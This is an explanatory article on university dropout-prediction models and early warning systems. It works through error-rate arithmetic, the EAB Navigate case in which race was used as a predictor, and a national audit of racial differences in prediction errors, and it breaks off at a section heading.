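# Predictive analytics in higher education and the unfair profiling of students

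## How universities predict which students will fail or leave

Predictive analytics in higher education uses statistical models, fitted to the records of past students, to forecast how current students will do. A risk score is a model's estimate of how likely a student is to fail a course, drop out or not graduate. Colleges usually pass these scores to an early warning system (also called an early alert system), software that uses risk scores or teachers' reports to flag students, which puts them on a list to contact. Staff are then supposed to contact these students without waiting for them to ask for help, which is called proactive advising.

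Supporters see predictive analytics as a way to reach students before they leave. Critics reply that the models often flag the wrong students, that these errors affect some groups more than others, and that being flagged may not help a student. Judging these criticisms requires knowing how the scores are calculated and what advisers can and cannot learn from them.

### Why colleges forecast, and how many do it

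Colleges lose tuition when students leave, and many depend on tuition more than they used to. *Fairness Theatre* (McConvey, Zhai and colleagues, 2026) links the spread of predictive systems in Ontario to a fall in public funding for the province's colleges, from 54 to 32 percent over a decade, which left them more dependent on student fees. U.S. colleges have further incentives to retain students. *Big Data on Campus*, a 2021 Education Next article by Kelli Bird, Benjamin Castleman and two co-authors, reports that about two thirds of states use performance-based funding, which ties a public college's yearly aid to its students' outcomes instead of its enrollment. Retention and graduation rates also count toward the U.S. News & World Report college rankings.

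Colleges also want to predict dropout to help students. Students who drop out default on their loans at the highest rates, and advisers are scarce, so a college that could tell who was about to leave could use its advisers' time better. *Selling Student Success* (Vasquez, Gándara and colleagues, 2026) examined 132 public marketing documents from 15 software vendors and found that, although the vendors talk about equity, they largely present dropout as a problem of institutional finances. The marketing is evidence of what vendors think will persuade colleges, which is a good clue to why colleges buy the software, but not proof.

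The newest figures on how many colleges use predictive analytics come from a survey of campus technology chiefs that the news outlet Inside Higher Ed and Hanover Research ran between March 13 and April 14, 2026. *2026 Survey of Campus Chief Technology/Information Officers* (Flaherty and Custer, 2026) reports that 54 percent of respondents said their institution used predictive analytics to identify at-risk students early, and 55 percent said it did so to predict enrollment and retention. Another 17 percent said their institution did not use it for student success at all. Early alert systems were more common, at 72 percent, probably because they can run on teachers' reports without a predictive model. Only 130 of the 2,379 people invited replied. The margin of error is 8 points, which does not account for any differences between the people who replied and those who did not.

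Older figures vary more widely. Vasquez and colleagues cite a 2018 survey across three higher education associations in which 89 percent of respondents reported using predictive analytics for some purpose. They also cite a 2019 estimate that about a third of American four-year institutions and 19 percent of public two-year colleges had contracts with commercial vendors. Bird and her co-authors report that 1,400 institutions had invested in the technology, at an estimated cost of $300,000 each per year. In a 2024 comparison from EDUCAUSE, an association for technology in higher education, the most common use of predictive analytics was to inform enrollment decisions, which only 33 percent reported. A fair but loose reading of the 2026 figures is that about half of American colleges use predictive analytics to identify students at risk.

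These systems are still growing in scope. *5 Ways AI Is Reshaping Student Success* (Bay, 2026) reports that Austin Community College in Texas began rolling out a platform to roughly 46,000 students in fall 2026. The platform is meant to combine data from across the college and catch problems earlier.

### From old records to an adviser's list

A college, or the vendor it hires, builds its model from the records of students whose outcomes it already knows. *Big Data on Campus* is a useful example because it explains its choices, which vendors rarely do. The study used 331,254 students who first enrolled in Virginia's community colleges between summer 2007 and summer 2012, and followed each for six years to see who graduated. Because of that wait, the model is trained on students who enrolled long before the ones it will score.

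Modelers then have to decide what counts as failure. In the Virginia study, success meant earning any college-level credential within six years, at a community college or a four-year school, and 34 percent of the students did so. A student who first earned a credential in her seventh year therefore counted as a failure. Other models predict whether a student will pass one course or register again next term. If a model uses only one college's enrollment records, a student who transfers to a better college counts as a dropout. Each definition produces a different list of students "at risk", though none of them is wrong.

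Predictive models nearly always use grades and credits earned as inputs, and often financial aid records. Vasquez and colleagues also list demographic variables, test scores, activity on the course website and scans of student ID cards at the gym or library. Some commercial models have included race. *A Unified Survival Benchmark for Temporal Dropout Risk Prediction in Learning Analytics* (da Silva, Eicher and Longo, 2026) compared many models on a public dataset from the Open University, a British distance-learning institution. Students' behavior over time, such as their weekly clicks on the course website, predicted withdrawal better than their demographic characteristics did. This is perhaps less surprising at a distance university, where nearly all study leaves a trace online, than it would be elsewhere.

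A trait left out of a model can still influence its predictions through proxies, which are variables, such as postal code, that carry information about the trait. When Bird and her co-authors dropped all demographic variables from their models, accuracy hardly changed because grades carried much of the same information. Black students in the sample had an average GPA of 2.13, compared with 2.63 for other students.

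Fitting the model means choosing weights for the inputs so that the estimates match what happened to past students as closely as possible. Logistic regression, a standard method, adds up the weighted inputs into a total *z* and converts it to a probability, 1/(1 + e^(−z)). With invented weights, for example, *z* might equal 1 − GPA + 0.5 × (weeks without a login). A student with a GPA of 3.0 who logs in every week then has *z* = −2 and a 12 percent risk of leaving, while a student with a GPA of 2.0 and two weeks without logging in has *z* = 0 and a 50 percent risk. Other common methods, such as random forests and gradient boosting, combine many small decision trees and can pick up patterns that a weighted sum would miss.

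Complex models predicted graduation only slightly better than ordinary linear regression in a comparison by Bird and her co-authors. They used the c-statistic, which measures how often a model gives a student who graduated a better score than one who did not. A score of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect. Linear regression initially scored 0.76. Its score rose to 0.81 when the researchers shortened students' histories to resemble the records of people still enrolled, and to 0.88 when they added richer inputs, including term-by-term performance. The best of the complex methods, a form of gradient boosting called XGBoost, scored 0.90.

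But the two methods disagreed about individual students. Of the students linear regression rated as high risk, XGBoost rated only 60 percent as high risk too. So a student's risk rating can depend on which algorithm the vendor chose, even when the algorithms perform about equally well overall. This seems to me the most troubling result in the study, and it is unrelated to race or income.

To turn a risk score into a flag, someone has to choose a cut-off. *Beyond Compliance* (Varadaraju and Vijayakumar, 2026) describes an imaginary but typical system that gives first-year students a weekly score from 0 to 100 based on four signs of trouble: no login for seven days, two missing assignments, attendance below 75 percent and a course average below 70 percent. Students who score 60 or more appear on an adviser's dashboard, and the adviser should write to them within 48 hours. Lowering the cut-off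 to 40 could multiply the number of flags and change the adviser's job, even though no student would be doing any worse than before.

In practice, universities tend to label as "at risk" only as many of the highest-risk students as their advisers have time to see, and that time is short. Flaherty (2026), in *The Priority?*, reports from a survey of 271 student success administrators that many institutions struggle to find the money and staff to try new approaches, and also struggle to collect and use student data.

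In the last step, advisers see the predictions on a dashboard. McConvey and colleagues describe a composite adviser, based on fieldwork, who opens her dashboard early in the fall term and finds forty flagged students, about a month's work. If a vendor supplies the model, she generally cannot find out why a student was flagged. She may not learn when to act, either. Da Silva, Eicher and Longo (2026), in *An Auditable Policy-Simulation Framework for Student Dropout in Intervention-Free Data*, point out that most early warning systems identify who is at risk but not when the risk peaks. They recompute risk every week and test a simple rule that flags anyone inactive on the course website for seven days.

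### Two kinds of mistake

In a hypothetical college with 1,000 first-year students, 200 will leave if nobody steps in. The college's model flags 120 of those 200, and also 160 of the 800 who would stay.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Would leave | 120 | 80 | 200 |
| Would stay | 160 | 640 | 800 |
| Total | 280 | 720 | 1,000 |

The model predicts that 160 of the 800 students who succeed will fail or leave. These students are false alarms, and the false alarm rate is their share of all students who succeed, or 20 percent. The model also predicts that 80 of the 200 students who fail or leave will succeed. These are missed students, and the missed-student rate is their share of all students who fail or leave, or 40 percent.

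Of the 280 students flagged as likely to leave, 160 would have stayed anyway, so 57 percent of the flags are wrong. If advisers work from lists of forty, the flagged students fill seven lists, and advisers spend four lists' worth of effort on students who were not going to leave.

The reason is the base rate, the share of a group that actually succeeds or fails. Students who stay outnumber those who leave four to one, so even a modest false alarm rate produces many false alarms. If only 100 of the 1,000 students were going to leave and the error rates stayed the same, the model would flag 60 students who would leave and 180 who would stay, so 75 percent of its flags would be wrong.

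Accuracy, the figure that vendors and newspapers like to quote, does not show any of this. The model is right about 760 students, or 76 percent, but a college that flagged nobody would be right about 800 and help no one. Accuracy alone is therefore a poor guide to whether a system is worth having. In the Virginia study, linear regression predicted 82 percent of outcomes correctly at a typical large college. That is less impressive than it sounds, because 34 percent of the sample graduated, so predicting that nobody would graduate would have been right about 66 percent of the time.

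Once advisers start calling flagged students, false alarms become harder to count. A flagged student who stays might have stayed anyway, or might have stayed because of the call. The college cannot tell which from its own records.

A model is calibrated if students with the same score succeed equally often, whatever group they belong to. For example, if it gives a hundred Black students and a hundred white students a 30 percent risk of leaving, about thirty in each group should leave. A calibrated model can still have a much higher false alarm rate for one group than for another, and this conflict arises whenever the groups leave at different overall rates.

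Researchers use "false positive" and "false negative" in opposite ways, depending on which outcome they count as positive. McConvey and colleagues count success as positive, so their "false negative" is a successful student who was flagged as at risk, and their "false positive" is a struggling student who was not flagged. In studies that count dropping out as positive, the terms are reversed.

### Four ways the profiling can be unfair

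Most complaints in the literature concern errors that affect some groups more than others. Suppose the 1,000 students fall into two groups of 500. In the first, 150 will leave and 350 will stay; in the second, 50 will leave and 450 will stay. If 110 of the 160 false alarms fall in the first group and 50 in the second, then 31 percent of the students who stay in the first group get a needless warning, against 11 percent in the second. The overall false alarm rate is still 20 percent, so a dashboard that reports only the total will not show the difference. Missed students can also be concentrated in one group, and those students don't get the help they need.

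Even if a model's errors are spread evenly across groups, a college that uses it may be judging students on traits they cannot change. One student on the composite adviser's list is nineteen and the first in her family to attend college. The model flagged her largely for her postal code, her funding source and her parents' education. She is doing well, and nothing she could do differently would get her off the list. Defenders usually reply that using such traits may steer extra help toward students whom colleges have served badly, which is a real benefit if the help is good. An Education Next article accepts this but adds that an "at risk" label could feed the doubts such students already have about whether they belong. Scoring behavior instead is at best a partial answer because, as Varadaraju and Vijayakumar note, a student with few logins may be studying offline, commuting for hours or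 sharing a laptop.

A student who does not know she has a score cannot point out that it is based on a mistake, and if the vendor keeps the model closed, the college cannot explain the score to her even if she asks. The system in *A Leakage-Aware Data Layer For Student Analytics* (2025), for example, sorts students into types, some of them "high-risk", and its designers withhold these labels from students to avoid stigmatizing them. That concern is reasonable, but while withholding the labels may spare students discouragement, it also takes away their chance to object, and it is easier for the college than telling them.

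Finally, a college can use the score against the student by encouraging her to withdraw before she counts in its statistics, or by steering her out of a demanding major. The score can also cause harm that nobody intends. *From Precision Medicine to Precision Education* (2026) warns that a risk label can lead staff to offer a student less support, and so cause the failure that the model predicted.

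How much a false alarm matters depends heavily on what the university does after flagging a student, even if the model and its error rates stay the same. When a flag leads to a friendly email, a false alarm takes some adviser time and may briefly upset the student, but failing to flag a student who needs help does more harm. False alarms become by far the more serious error when flagged students are pressured to leave.

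### Why high risk is not the same as needing help

Even a perfect model would predict only that a student is likely to leave, not what is wrong. *On the Actionability of Outcome Prediction* (2023) explains this problem in terms of a student's hidden state. A forecast of poor results does not show whether she lacks preparation or money, and tutoring will not fix a lack of money. When Flaherty (2025), in *2025 Survey of College and University Student Success Administrators*, asked 204 administrators to name the greatest obstacles to student success, 51 percent cited mental health, 49 percent financial constraints and 48 percent inadequate academic preparation. Students facing any one of these obstacles could have the same risk score.

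Some students rated high risk don't need help, because they are leaving for a good job or a better school. Others are in trouble but rated low risk. For example, an adviser might never hear about an international student who is struggling in his third language, because the model gives him a low risk score if most past international students at the college finished.

Even where risk and need coincide, the neediest students may not be the ones whose behavior the available help would change. The best evidence comes from *Machine Learning Who to Nudge* (Athey, Keleher and Spiess, 2023). In 2017 and 2018, the City University of New York and the nonprofit ideas42 randomly assigned over 53,000 community college students to receive either text and email reminders to renew their federal financial aid applications or no reminders. The reminders raised on-time filing from 37 to 43 percent in the first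 year and from 38 to 50 percent in the second. Athey and her co-authors then examined which students a college should contact if it could not contact them all. Choosing the students least likely to file, the equivalent of flagging those at highest risk, did very badly. Choosing those in the middle did best, and on the first year's data the preferred policy captured around 75 percent of the benefit while reaching only half the students.

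A simple calculation shows why that can happen. Suppose a reminder doubles every student's odds of filing (the chance of filing divided by the chance of not filing). A student with a 5 percent chance of filing would gain about 4.5 percentage points, one at 50 percent about 17, and one at 90 percent about 5. The reminder has its largest effect on students whose chance is near 50 percent. The researchers' best-performing simple model rested on an assumption of this form.

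A text message about a form is a small intervention, and filing the form on time doesn't mean a student will stay enrolled. A grant or a year of tutoring might do most for the students at greatest risk, but the trial gives universities reason to test that assumption. Some institutions have stopped assuming that the students at greatest risk benefit most. *Stabilising Learner Trajectories* (2025) describes a randomized trial in which staff contacted students with a 31 to 40 percent predicted chance of completing, but not those with the lowest predicted chances.

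Most colleges still rank students by risk, and Athey and colleagues give the practical reason. Anyone with old records can build a model of who tends to fail, but a college has to run an experiment to learn who responds to help, and that means withholding the help from some students for a while.

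## EAB Navigate and the use of race as a predictor

In March 2021 Todd Feathers revealed in The Markup, a technology news outlet, that several large American universities were using students' race to predict who would drop out. The predictions came from Navigate, advising software that the education company EAB supplied to more than 500 schools. Feathers obtained student data from four public universities: Texas A&M, Houston, Wisconsin–Milwaukee and the University of Massachusetts (UMass) Amherst. Navigate rated Black students at these universities high risk at two to four times the rate of white students, according to The Markup's follow-up at the end of that month, *Texas A&M Drops "Race" from Student Risk Algorithm Following Markup Investigation* (2021).

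### How the records became public

Vendors seldom publish their models, but public universities have to answer public-records requests. Feathers filed his through MuckRock, a website that sends such requests and posts the correspondence. In October 2020 he asked the University of Houston for its students' risk scores in aggregate, broken down by race, gender, major and grade band, and for any validation studies. The correspondence, *EAB risk score reports (University Of Houston)* (Feathers, 2020), includes the university's reply that it could release nothing until the Texas attorney general had ruled, because the request involved a company's information. EAB's legal staff submitted a response. Houston eventually released what the attorney general judged to be public, and Feathers attached the data to later requests as an example of what he wanted.

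Other universities were quicker. Wisconsin–Milwaukee sent its records within a week of his final request (*EAB aggregate risk data*, Feathers, 2020), and Texas A&M answered in about two weeks (*Texas A&M EAB data request*, Feathers, 2020).

UMass Amherst released risk scores but withheld every count of 20 or fewer students to protect their privacy. It could not provide risk by race and major together because too many of the groups were that small. Feathers had also asked for EAB's reports on how the model worked. The university replied in *UMass EAB data request* (Feathers, 2020) that it did not have them, and passed on a message from EAB asking it to withhold them as trade secrets. EAB wrote that it had provided the reports to UMass under a promise of confidentiality, which seems to contradict the university's answer. Reports of the same kind for Wisconsin–Milwaukee and South Dakota State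 University did become public and are the best evidence of how Navigate's scores work.

### What a Navigate score measures

EAB fits a separate model for each client, using records of that client's former students. Feathers found that these records covered from two to ten or more years. For Wisconsin–Milwaukee, EAB used degree-seeking students who had enrolled between August 2006 and September 2018. EAB's *Student Success Predictive Model Report* (2020) for that university defines the score as the probability that a student will return the next term or graduate before then. EAB's report of the same name for South Dakota State (2020) uses a longer horizon, the next fall.

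Journalists have described the score differently. The Markup's follow-up calls it the likelihood that a student will drop out of school if she stays in her chosen major. Julia Angwin, then The Markup's editor, wrote in *The Rise—and the Recurring Bias—of Risk Assessment Algorithms* (2021) that the software predicts which students are likely not to graduate within their chosen major. A student who leaves chemistry for history and graduates on time would count as a failure under Angwin's definition but a success under EAB's. EAB's wording better describes the score at the two universities whose reports are public, though EAB's models differ from client to client.

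Advisers first see whether a student is rated at high, moderate or low risk of dropping out within their current major. A function called Major Explorer then shows how that risk might fall if the student switched to another field.

The category comes from five models, one for each stage of a student's career: before enrollment, the first day, 1 to 60 credits, 61 to 120 credits, and more than 120. Each is a form of logistic regression, which turns a weighted sum of the inputs into a probability. The inputs change with the stage. At Wisconsin–Milwaukee, the model for students who have not yet enrolled has only ten, including high school grades, class rank, type of admission, gender and race. After a term or two, college grades and credits contribute most to the prediction.

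EAB calls an input a "high impact predictor" if it accounts for more than 5 percent of the variation in scores among students at a given stage. Race met that standard at Wisconsin–Milwaukee before enrollment and on the first day, and was a minor input in the three later models. At South Dakota State, race was an input at every stage but never a high impact one.

The label does not show whether race accounted for 6 percent of the variation or 40, or which students' scores it lowered. EAB also warned its clients that inputs overlap, so a variable can gain or lose the label when the company refits the model, and that no variable on the list should be treated as a cause. Still, the reports show that race was an explicit input, and that at Wisconsin–Milwaukee it counted most when the university had the least information about a student, around the time many students are choosing a major.

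The same report includes test results that can be used to estimate how often the Wisconsin–Milwaukee model was wrong. EAB tested the model on past students it had set aside and compared it with a simple ranking by grade point average. If the university contacted the quarter of students with the worst scores, it would reach 47 percent of those who were going to leave, compared with 35 percent if it ranked students by GPA alone. EAB's figures imply that about a quarter of the students in the test did not return. Out of 1,000 students, 250 would leave, and a list of 250 names would include about 120 of them and about 130 students who were going to stay. The model would therefore wrongly flag about 17 percent of the students who stayed and miss 53 percent of those who left. A list based on GPAs, which the university already had, would have found about 90 of the students who left.

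The model found roughly 30 more of the right students per thousand, but just over half the students on its list would be false alarms. EAB nonetheless told the university that the model "can be used confidently to both assess individual students" and plan outreach campaigns. That claim is fair for campaigns but much less so for assessing individuals.

Clients may not have read these reports closely. The one for South Dakota State includes a figure that can hardly be right. EAB calculated that if the university contacted a quarter of its students, choosing them with a perfect model would reach 5.68 times as many future leavers as choosing them at random. A random quarter should include about a quarter of the leavers, so even reaching all of them would be only four times as many.

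### What the racial gap does and does not prove

A gap of two to four times is large, and it comes from the universities' own data, but it does not show how many Black students Navigate wrongly rated high risk. The universities gave Feathers scores for current students, whose outcomes were not yet known, so he could compare how often each group was rated high risk but not how often those ratings were wrong.

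Groups can drop out at different rates, so a model can rate one group high risk more often without making more errors about it. If 10 percent of white students and 25 percent of Black students at a university drop out, a model that made no mistakes would rate Black students high risk two and a half times as often. Angwin's newsletter compares Navigate with a criminal justice tool that her earlier team at ProPublica had investigated. Those journalists could check predictions against later arrests, and they found that when the tool was wrong, it was twice as likely to have wrongly predicted an arrest for a Black defendant as for a white one. Feathers had no equivalent evidence about Navigate. EAB's reports would not have provided it, since they break down the model's performance by credits earned, transfer status and grade band, but not by race.

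A defender of the software could say that the scores only reflect a real difference between racial groups in how many students leave. One answer from critics is that the university partly caused that difference. If a model is trained on a decade in which a university served its Black students badly, it will predict similar outcomes for current Black students, even though they were in primary school at the time.

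The other answer concerns individuals. When race is an input, two students of different races with otherwise identical records get different scores. In an invented example, two applicants, one Black and one white, both intend to study chemistry and have a weighted sum of −0.8 before race is included, which gives each a 31 percent risk of leaving. If the model adds 0.4 for a Black applicant, her sum rises to −0.4 and her risk to 40 percent. With a cut-off at 35 percent, her adviser sees a high-risk student, and the white applicant's adviser does not. The difference comes from the average record of other Black students, not from anything she has done.

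Angwin concedes that the racial gap might be less concerning if universities used the scores only to offer extra support. The more serious charge is that Navigate encouraged advisers to move Black students out of the sciences.

### The steering argument

The argument has five steps:

1. Navigate rates Black students high risk more often than white students.
2. Navigate shows advisers that a student's risk might fall in a different major.
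3. Advisers who see this encourage high-risk students to switch.
4. Students take the advice.
5. As a result, more Black students leave science, math and engineering than would have left without the software.

Feathers documented the racial gap with the universities' data, and he also documented the design of Major Explorer. He had less evidence for the claim about advisers. Faculty members told him that the software encourages them to steer high-risk students into "easier" majors, especially away from math and science. The Markup also found that universities rarely, if ever, told faculty and advisers how EAB calculated the scores or trained them to interpret the results. It is therefore plausible that advisers took the categories at face value. But the faculty members were describing pressure, and their accounts don't measure what advisers said to students.

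The Markup reported no study of students who had changed majors because of a score, and no comparison of how often Black and white students switched majors before and after a university adopted Navigate. Experts inferred an effect on students' choice of major from the software's design and the racial gap in its scores. Their inference has some precedent. Ruha Benjamin, who studies race and technology at Princeton, told The Markup that college advisers already discourage Black, Latino and Indigenous students from certain majors. "But now these gatekeepers are armed with 'complex' math," she said.

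The evidence shows only that advisers may steer students of color away from the sciences, but some accounts say that this has happened. In The Markup's follow-up article, experts thought the design was "likely" to result in students of color being encouraged to leave the sciences, but the subheading says universities are "steering Black kids away from the sciences". The MacArthur Foundation's *Race used as factor for student risk algorithm* says that the algorithms pushed Black students out of math and science. The Journal of Blacks in Higher Education's *Universities Use Software That Assigns Race as a High Impact Predictor* is more careful and warns only that advisers may steer students this way.

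Steering may sometimes help students, since one who finishes a degree in sociology may well be better off than one who drops out of engineering. But this defense works only if changing majors would lower the student's risk, and EAB's reports give reason to doubt that Major Explorer can show that it would.

One input at Wisconsin–Milwaukee is the average success rate of students in the same major. If 90 percent of chemistry students succeed, every chemistry student gets a 90 on this input, regardless of her own record. This input was a high-impact predictor on the first day, between 1 and 60 credits, and after 120. So when an adviser tries out a different major for a student, part of the score changes simply because that major has a different average.

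The Black applicant with a 40 percent risk in chemistry would have a 27 percent risk in communications if students there succeed more often and this difference takes 0.6 off her weighted sum. She would leave the high-risk category even though her preparation, finances and working hours had not changed. The lower figure may be accurate if communications is better taught or suits her better. But if its students do well because they arrive with more money or better schooling, she will have the same difficulties after switching. The model cannot distinguish these cases. Although EAB told clients in the same report that the model's inputs do not show causes, Major Explorer encourages advisers to read them as if they did.

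The white applicant's risk also falls if he switches, from 31 percent to 20. But his adviser has less reason to look at other majors, because he was not rated high-risk. A racial gap in the risk categories could therefore lead to a racial gap in advice, even if every adviser responded to the same screen in the same way. It is not known whether this happened at any of the four universities. A university could easily check by comparing how many students just above and just below the high-risk cut-off changed majors.

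### How EAB and the universities responded

In EAB's first response, executive Ed Venit told Feathers that universities decide which variables to use, and that EAB offers race as an option to highlight disparities and "prod schools to take action to break the pattern".

The aim is respectable, but it does not require putting race into a student's score. A university knows its students' race and can tabulate the scores by race whether or not the model uses it. The disparity also could not prompt administrators to act if they did not know how the model used race. Representatives of Texas A&M, UMass Amherst and Wisconsin–Milwaukee all said they did not know exactly how EAB's algorithms weighed race and other variables. The Markup found that in several cases administrators were unaware that the model used race at all.

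By the end of March 2021, EAB had softened its position. Spokesperson John Michaels said that the company's partner schools held differing views on the value of demographic data and that EAB was working with them to review how the data was used.

The universities reacted very differently:

| University | Response by March 30, 2021 |
|---|---|
| Texas A&M | Announced it would stop showing risk scores on advisers' dashboards; asked EAB for new models without race |
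| UMass Amherst | Seems to have hidden the scores from some users; declined to confirm any change |
| Houston | Made no changes |
| Wisconsin–Milwaukee | Did not respond to questions |

Three other universities in the original investigation, South Dakota State, Texas Tech and Kansas State, did not respond either. At UMass Amherst, the statistician Maryclare Griffin said the option to view scores seemed to have disappeared for some users, but another professor could still see them.

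Texas A&M took the scores off advisers' dashboards and asked EAB for a model that doesn't use race. Removing the scores keeps a biased score from influencing an adviser's conversation with a student about majors, but it also gives up any benefit they provided. A model without race would still give advisers scores, and is meant to make them fairer. The Markup's headline credited the university with dropping race, but at that point the university had only asked EAB to do so.

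### Would deleting race make the scores fairer?

Removing race as a predictor would stop students with the same record from getting different scores because of their race, and for many people that is reason enough to do it. But it might not close the gap between groups. Iris Palmer, who studies predictive analytics at the think tank New America and has written a guide to it for colleges, told The Markup that she did not think removing race would solve the problem or necessarily improve the situation. She said algorithms can predict race from combinations of other data, such as zip code, high school name and family income.

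At the University of Wisconsin–Milwaukee, the most likely proxies for race would include class rank, type of admission and whether a student's parents went to college. Removing race from the model would probably change scores most before enrollment, when race was one of ten inputs. It might hardly change them after 60 credits, when race was already a minor input among more than two dozen.

*Should College Dropout Prediction Models Include Protected Attributes?* (Yu, Lee and Kizilcec, 2021) compared dropout models for a large American research university with and without protected attributes, including whether a student belonged to an underrepresented minority. Including these attributes did not change overall accuracy and made the predictions only marginally fairer. On these results, EAB's clients could have left race out without losing accuracy, but leaving it out would not by itself have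 made the errors more equal.

A model could be fairer if it included students' race, because the same grade can mean different things in different groups. Suppose Black students with a 2.5 GPA return more often than white students with the same GPA. If white students are the larger group, a model without race as an input will mostly learn their pattern and overestimate the risk that Black students will leave.

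Other research is inconclusive. Vasquez and colleagues summarize the literature as finding that commonly used predictors tend to overestimate failure for racially minoritized students, by an amount that depends partly on which variables the modelers choose. Sanchez (2025), in a report for the testing company ACT, concludes that leaving race out of models of college success introduces no notable bias and may make them fairer. Sanchez also favors models that use ACT scores, so ACT has an interest in the findings. In Virginia's community colleges, dropping demographic variables hardly affected accuracy, and Bird and her co-authors found that simple corrections for bias worked differently in two models built for that system.

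Some Navigate clients, including Georgia State University and the University of Oregon, had left race out before The Markup's investigation. Oregon told Feathers, in *University of Oregon EAB data request* (2020), that no report from the system could break down risk scores by race because its Navigate dataset did not include race. Leaving race out was meant to prevent unequal treatment, but it also removed the easiest way to check for it. A university can avoid this by keeping race out of the model but holding it in a separate file for audits.

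Palmer sees potential value in prediction if universities train their staff in how the algorithms work and the software concisely explains which factors produced each student's score, which she called "a big if". She also argued that universities should have investigated why the scores differed by race before they signed multiyear contracts.

EAB has since published advice that overlaps with hers. In an undated guide to equitable models, written after the start of the pandemic, EAB recommends that students affected by a model should at least be able to ask about it, and that universities should track how well it performs for different demographic groups. EAB also says it gives each Navigate client a report listing the model's variables and accuracy, and a new report each time it refreshes the model. One of the guide's examples comes close to the steering problem. If a model flags students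 with financial need as less likely to succeed in science and engineering majors, a university can recruit fewer of them or build better support for them, and EAB favors support.

The guide does not state whether Navigate's models still use race. Little new information has become public since 2021, and Vasquez and colleagues, in a paper revised in July 2026, still rely on Feathers's records to describe the inputs to EAB's predictions. Anyone who wants to know whether a particular university uses race today would have to ask for its latest report, as Feathers did.

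### How vendors describe the students they score

Some universities did not know how the models they had bought worked, though the vendors did, so it helps to know how vendors present their products. Vasquez and colleagues first released their study of vendors' marketing in 2025. They examined the emphasis that 15 companies placed on institutional finances, how the companies defined the problem they offered to solve, and how they portrayed students.

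Their method comes from research on how social movements name a problem, assign blame for it and propose a solution. They applied it to software companies and found that vendors consistently put most of the blame on a lack of insight from data. According to the vendors, colleges kept their records in separate systems, lacked the staff to analyze them and ignored information about students' behavior. A company that sells data analysis has an obvious reason to see the problem this way. This diagnosis also leaves out the possibility that a college already knows why its students leave and has not paid to do anything about it.

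Vasquez and colleagues also found that the vendors acknowledged structural barriers facing students but rarely recognized students' strengths, such as speaking several languages, having support from family and community, and knowing how to get through institutions that were not designed for people like them. This criticism is weaker than the others, because marketing for software that detects risk will naturally focus on risk, and public brochures are limited evidence of what advisers think of students. But the scores themselves also leave out these strengths. In the Wisconsin–Milwaukee model, a student's ability to hold down a job and raise a child while passing her courses appears only as a low number of credits attempted.

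More usefully, the researchers observe that the models treat the student as the thing to fix. They cite an ethnographic study by Whitman (2020), in which university administrators sorted predictors into traits that students cannot change and behaviors they can, and defined success in terms of the behaviors. Whitman argued that this let the university shift the burden of success onto students. Major Explorer fits this pattern well, since a student can change her major but not her race.

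Vasquez and colleagues point out that low average success among students in a major could indicate a problem with the department. If chemistry students at a university leave far more often than others, an administrator could look for problems in the introductory chemistry courses. Navigate instead included that average in each student's risk score and showed advisers how the risk would change if the student switched majors.

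## A national test of who is wrongly predicted to fail

Feathers's records could not show how often Navigate's ratings were wrong, because that requires students whose outcomes are already known. For *Inside the Black Box* (2023), Gándara, Anahideh and colleagues used data on such students from a national survey that followed its participants for ten years. AERA Open, a journal of the American Educational Research Association, published the final version in July 2024.

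### How the test worked

The Education Longitudinal Study of 2002 is a federal survey of a nationally representative sample of 15,244 students who were in tenth grade that year. Gándara and colleagues limited their analysis to those who had attended a four-year college. They counted students as successful if they held at least a bachelor's degree at the last interview, eight years after the class was due to finish high school.

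The researchers gave their models fewer than thirty inputs, all common in earlier prediction studies, including family background, standardized test scores, type of high school, and first-year college grades and credits. Because the models use college grades, which an admissions office can't know, they are closer to the ones colleges run on enrolled students.

Gándara and colleagues tried four kinds of model. Two were logistic regression and random forests. The others were decision trees, which sort students with a series of yes-or-no questions, and support vector machines, which find the boundary that best separates past graduates from everyone else. The researchers trained each model on a random 80 percent of the students and used it to predict the outcomes of the other 20 percent, keeping the mix of races and outcomes the same in both groups. They repeated this with 30 random splits and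 averaged the results.

All four models predicted roughly 77 percent of outcomes correctly. But about 74 percent of the students graduated, so predicting that every student would graduate would have been nearly as accurate.

### Whom the models got wrong

The models wrongly predicted failure for 19 of every 100 Black students who graduated. AERA's press release for the study, *Algorithms Used by Universities to Predict Student Success May Be Racially Biased* (2024), gives this figure and the other rates in the first two rows below, but it mislabels the missed-student rates for Black and Hispanic students as "false negative" rates. The remaining rows combine those rates with the graduation rates in the early version of the paper to show what would happen to 100 typical students from each group.

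| | White | Asian | Black | Hispanic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| False alarms per 100 students who graduate | 12 | 6 | 19 | 21 |
| Missed students per 100 who do not graduate | 65 | 73 | 33 | 28 |
| **Per 100 students in the group:** | | | | |
| Graduate | 76 | 74 | 63 | 67 |
| Predicted to graduate | 82 | 89 | 63 | 62 |
| False alarms | 9 | 4 | 12 | 14 |
| Missed students | 16 | 19 | 12 | 9 |
| All errors | 25 | 23 | 24 | 23 |

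The models made 23 to 25 errors per 100 students in every group, as the bottom row shows, which does not support Gándara's statement to AERA that they were less accurate for Black and Hispanic students. The kind of error differed, though. When the models were wrong about a white or Asian student, they had usually been too optimistic. Their errors about Black students were evenly divided between too optimistic and too pessimistic, so they predicted about the right number of Black graduates but were often wrong about which students would graduate. Hispanic students were the only group for which the models predicted too few graduates overall.

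The rates for Black and Hispanic students are based on far fewer people than the 15,244 in the press release, which is the size of the survey before the researchers removed students who had not attended a four-year college and those with missing answers. They don't state how many remained, but the early version gives the Black graduation rate as 62.766 percent. That is 59 out of 94, and no smaller group can produce that figure. *Auditing the Imputation Effect on Fairness of Predictive Analytics in Higher Education* (Anahideh, Nezami and colleagues, 2021) also has exactly 94 Black students in its sample of 1,235, which comes from the same survey with incomplete records dropped.

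If the published rates come from a sample of that size, each test included about 12 Black students who graduated and 7 who did not. Missing one more or one fewer of those 7 would change the missed-student rate by 14 percentage points. The early version describes a single split in which the missed-student rate for Black students was zero and their false alarm rate was 8 percent, both far from the averages. Repeating the test 30 times reduces the effect of chance in any one split, but every test draws on the same 94 people.

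The 19 percent false alarm rate for Black students is based on 59 graduates, so it has a margin of error of about 10 points either way, and its difference from the white rate of 12 percent could be chance. The difference between missed-student rates of 33 and 65 percent is too large to be chance. The study's best-supported finding, which got less attention, is therefore that the models overlooked most of the white and Asian students who did not graduate.

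### Where the gap comes from

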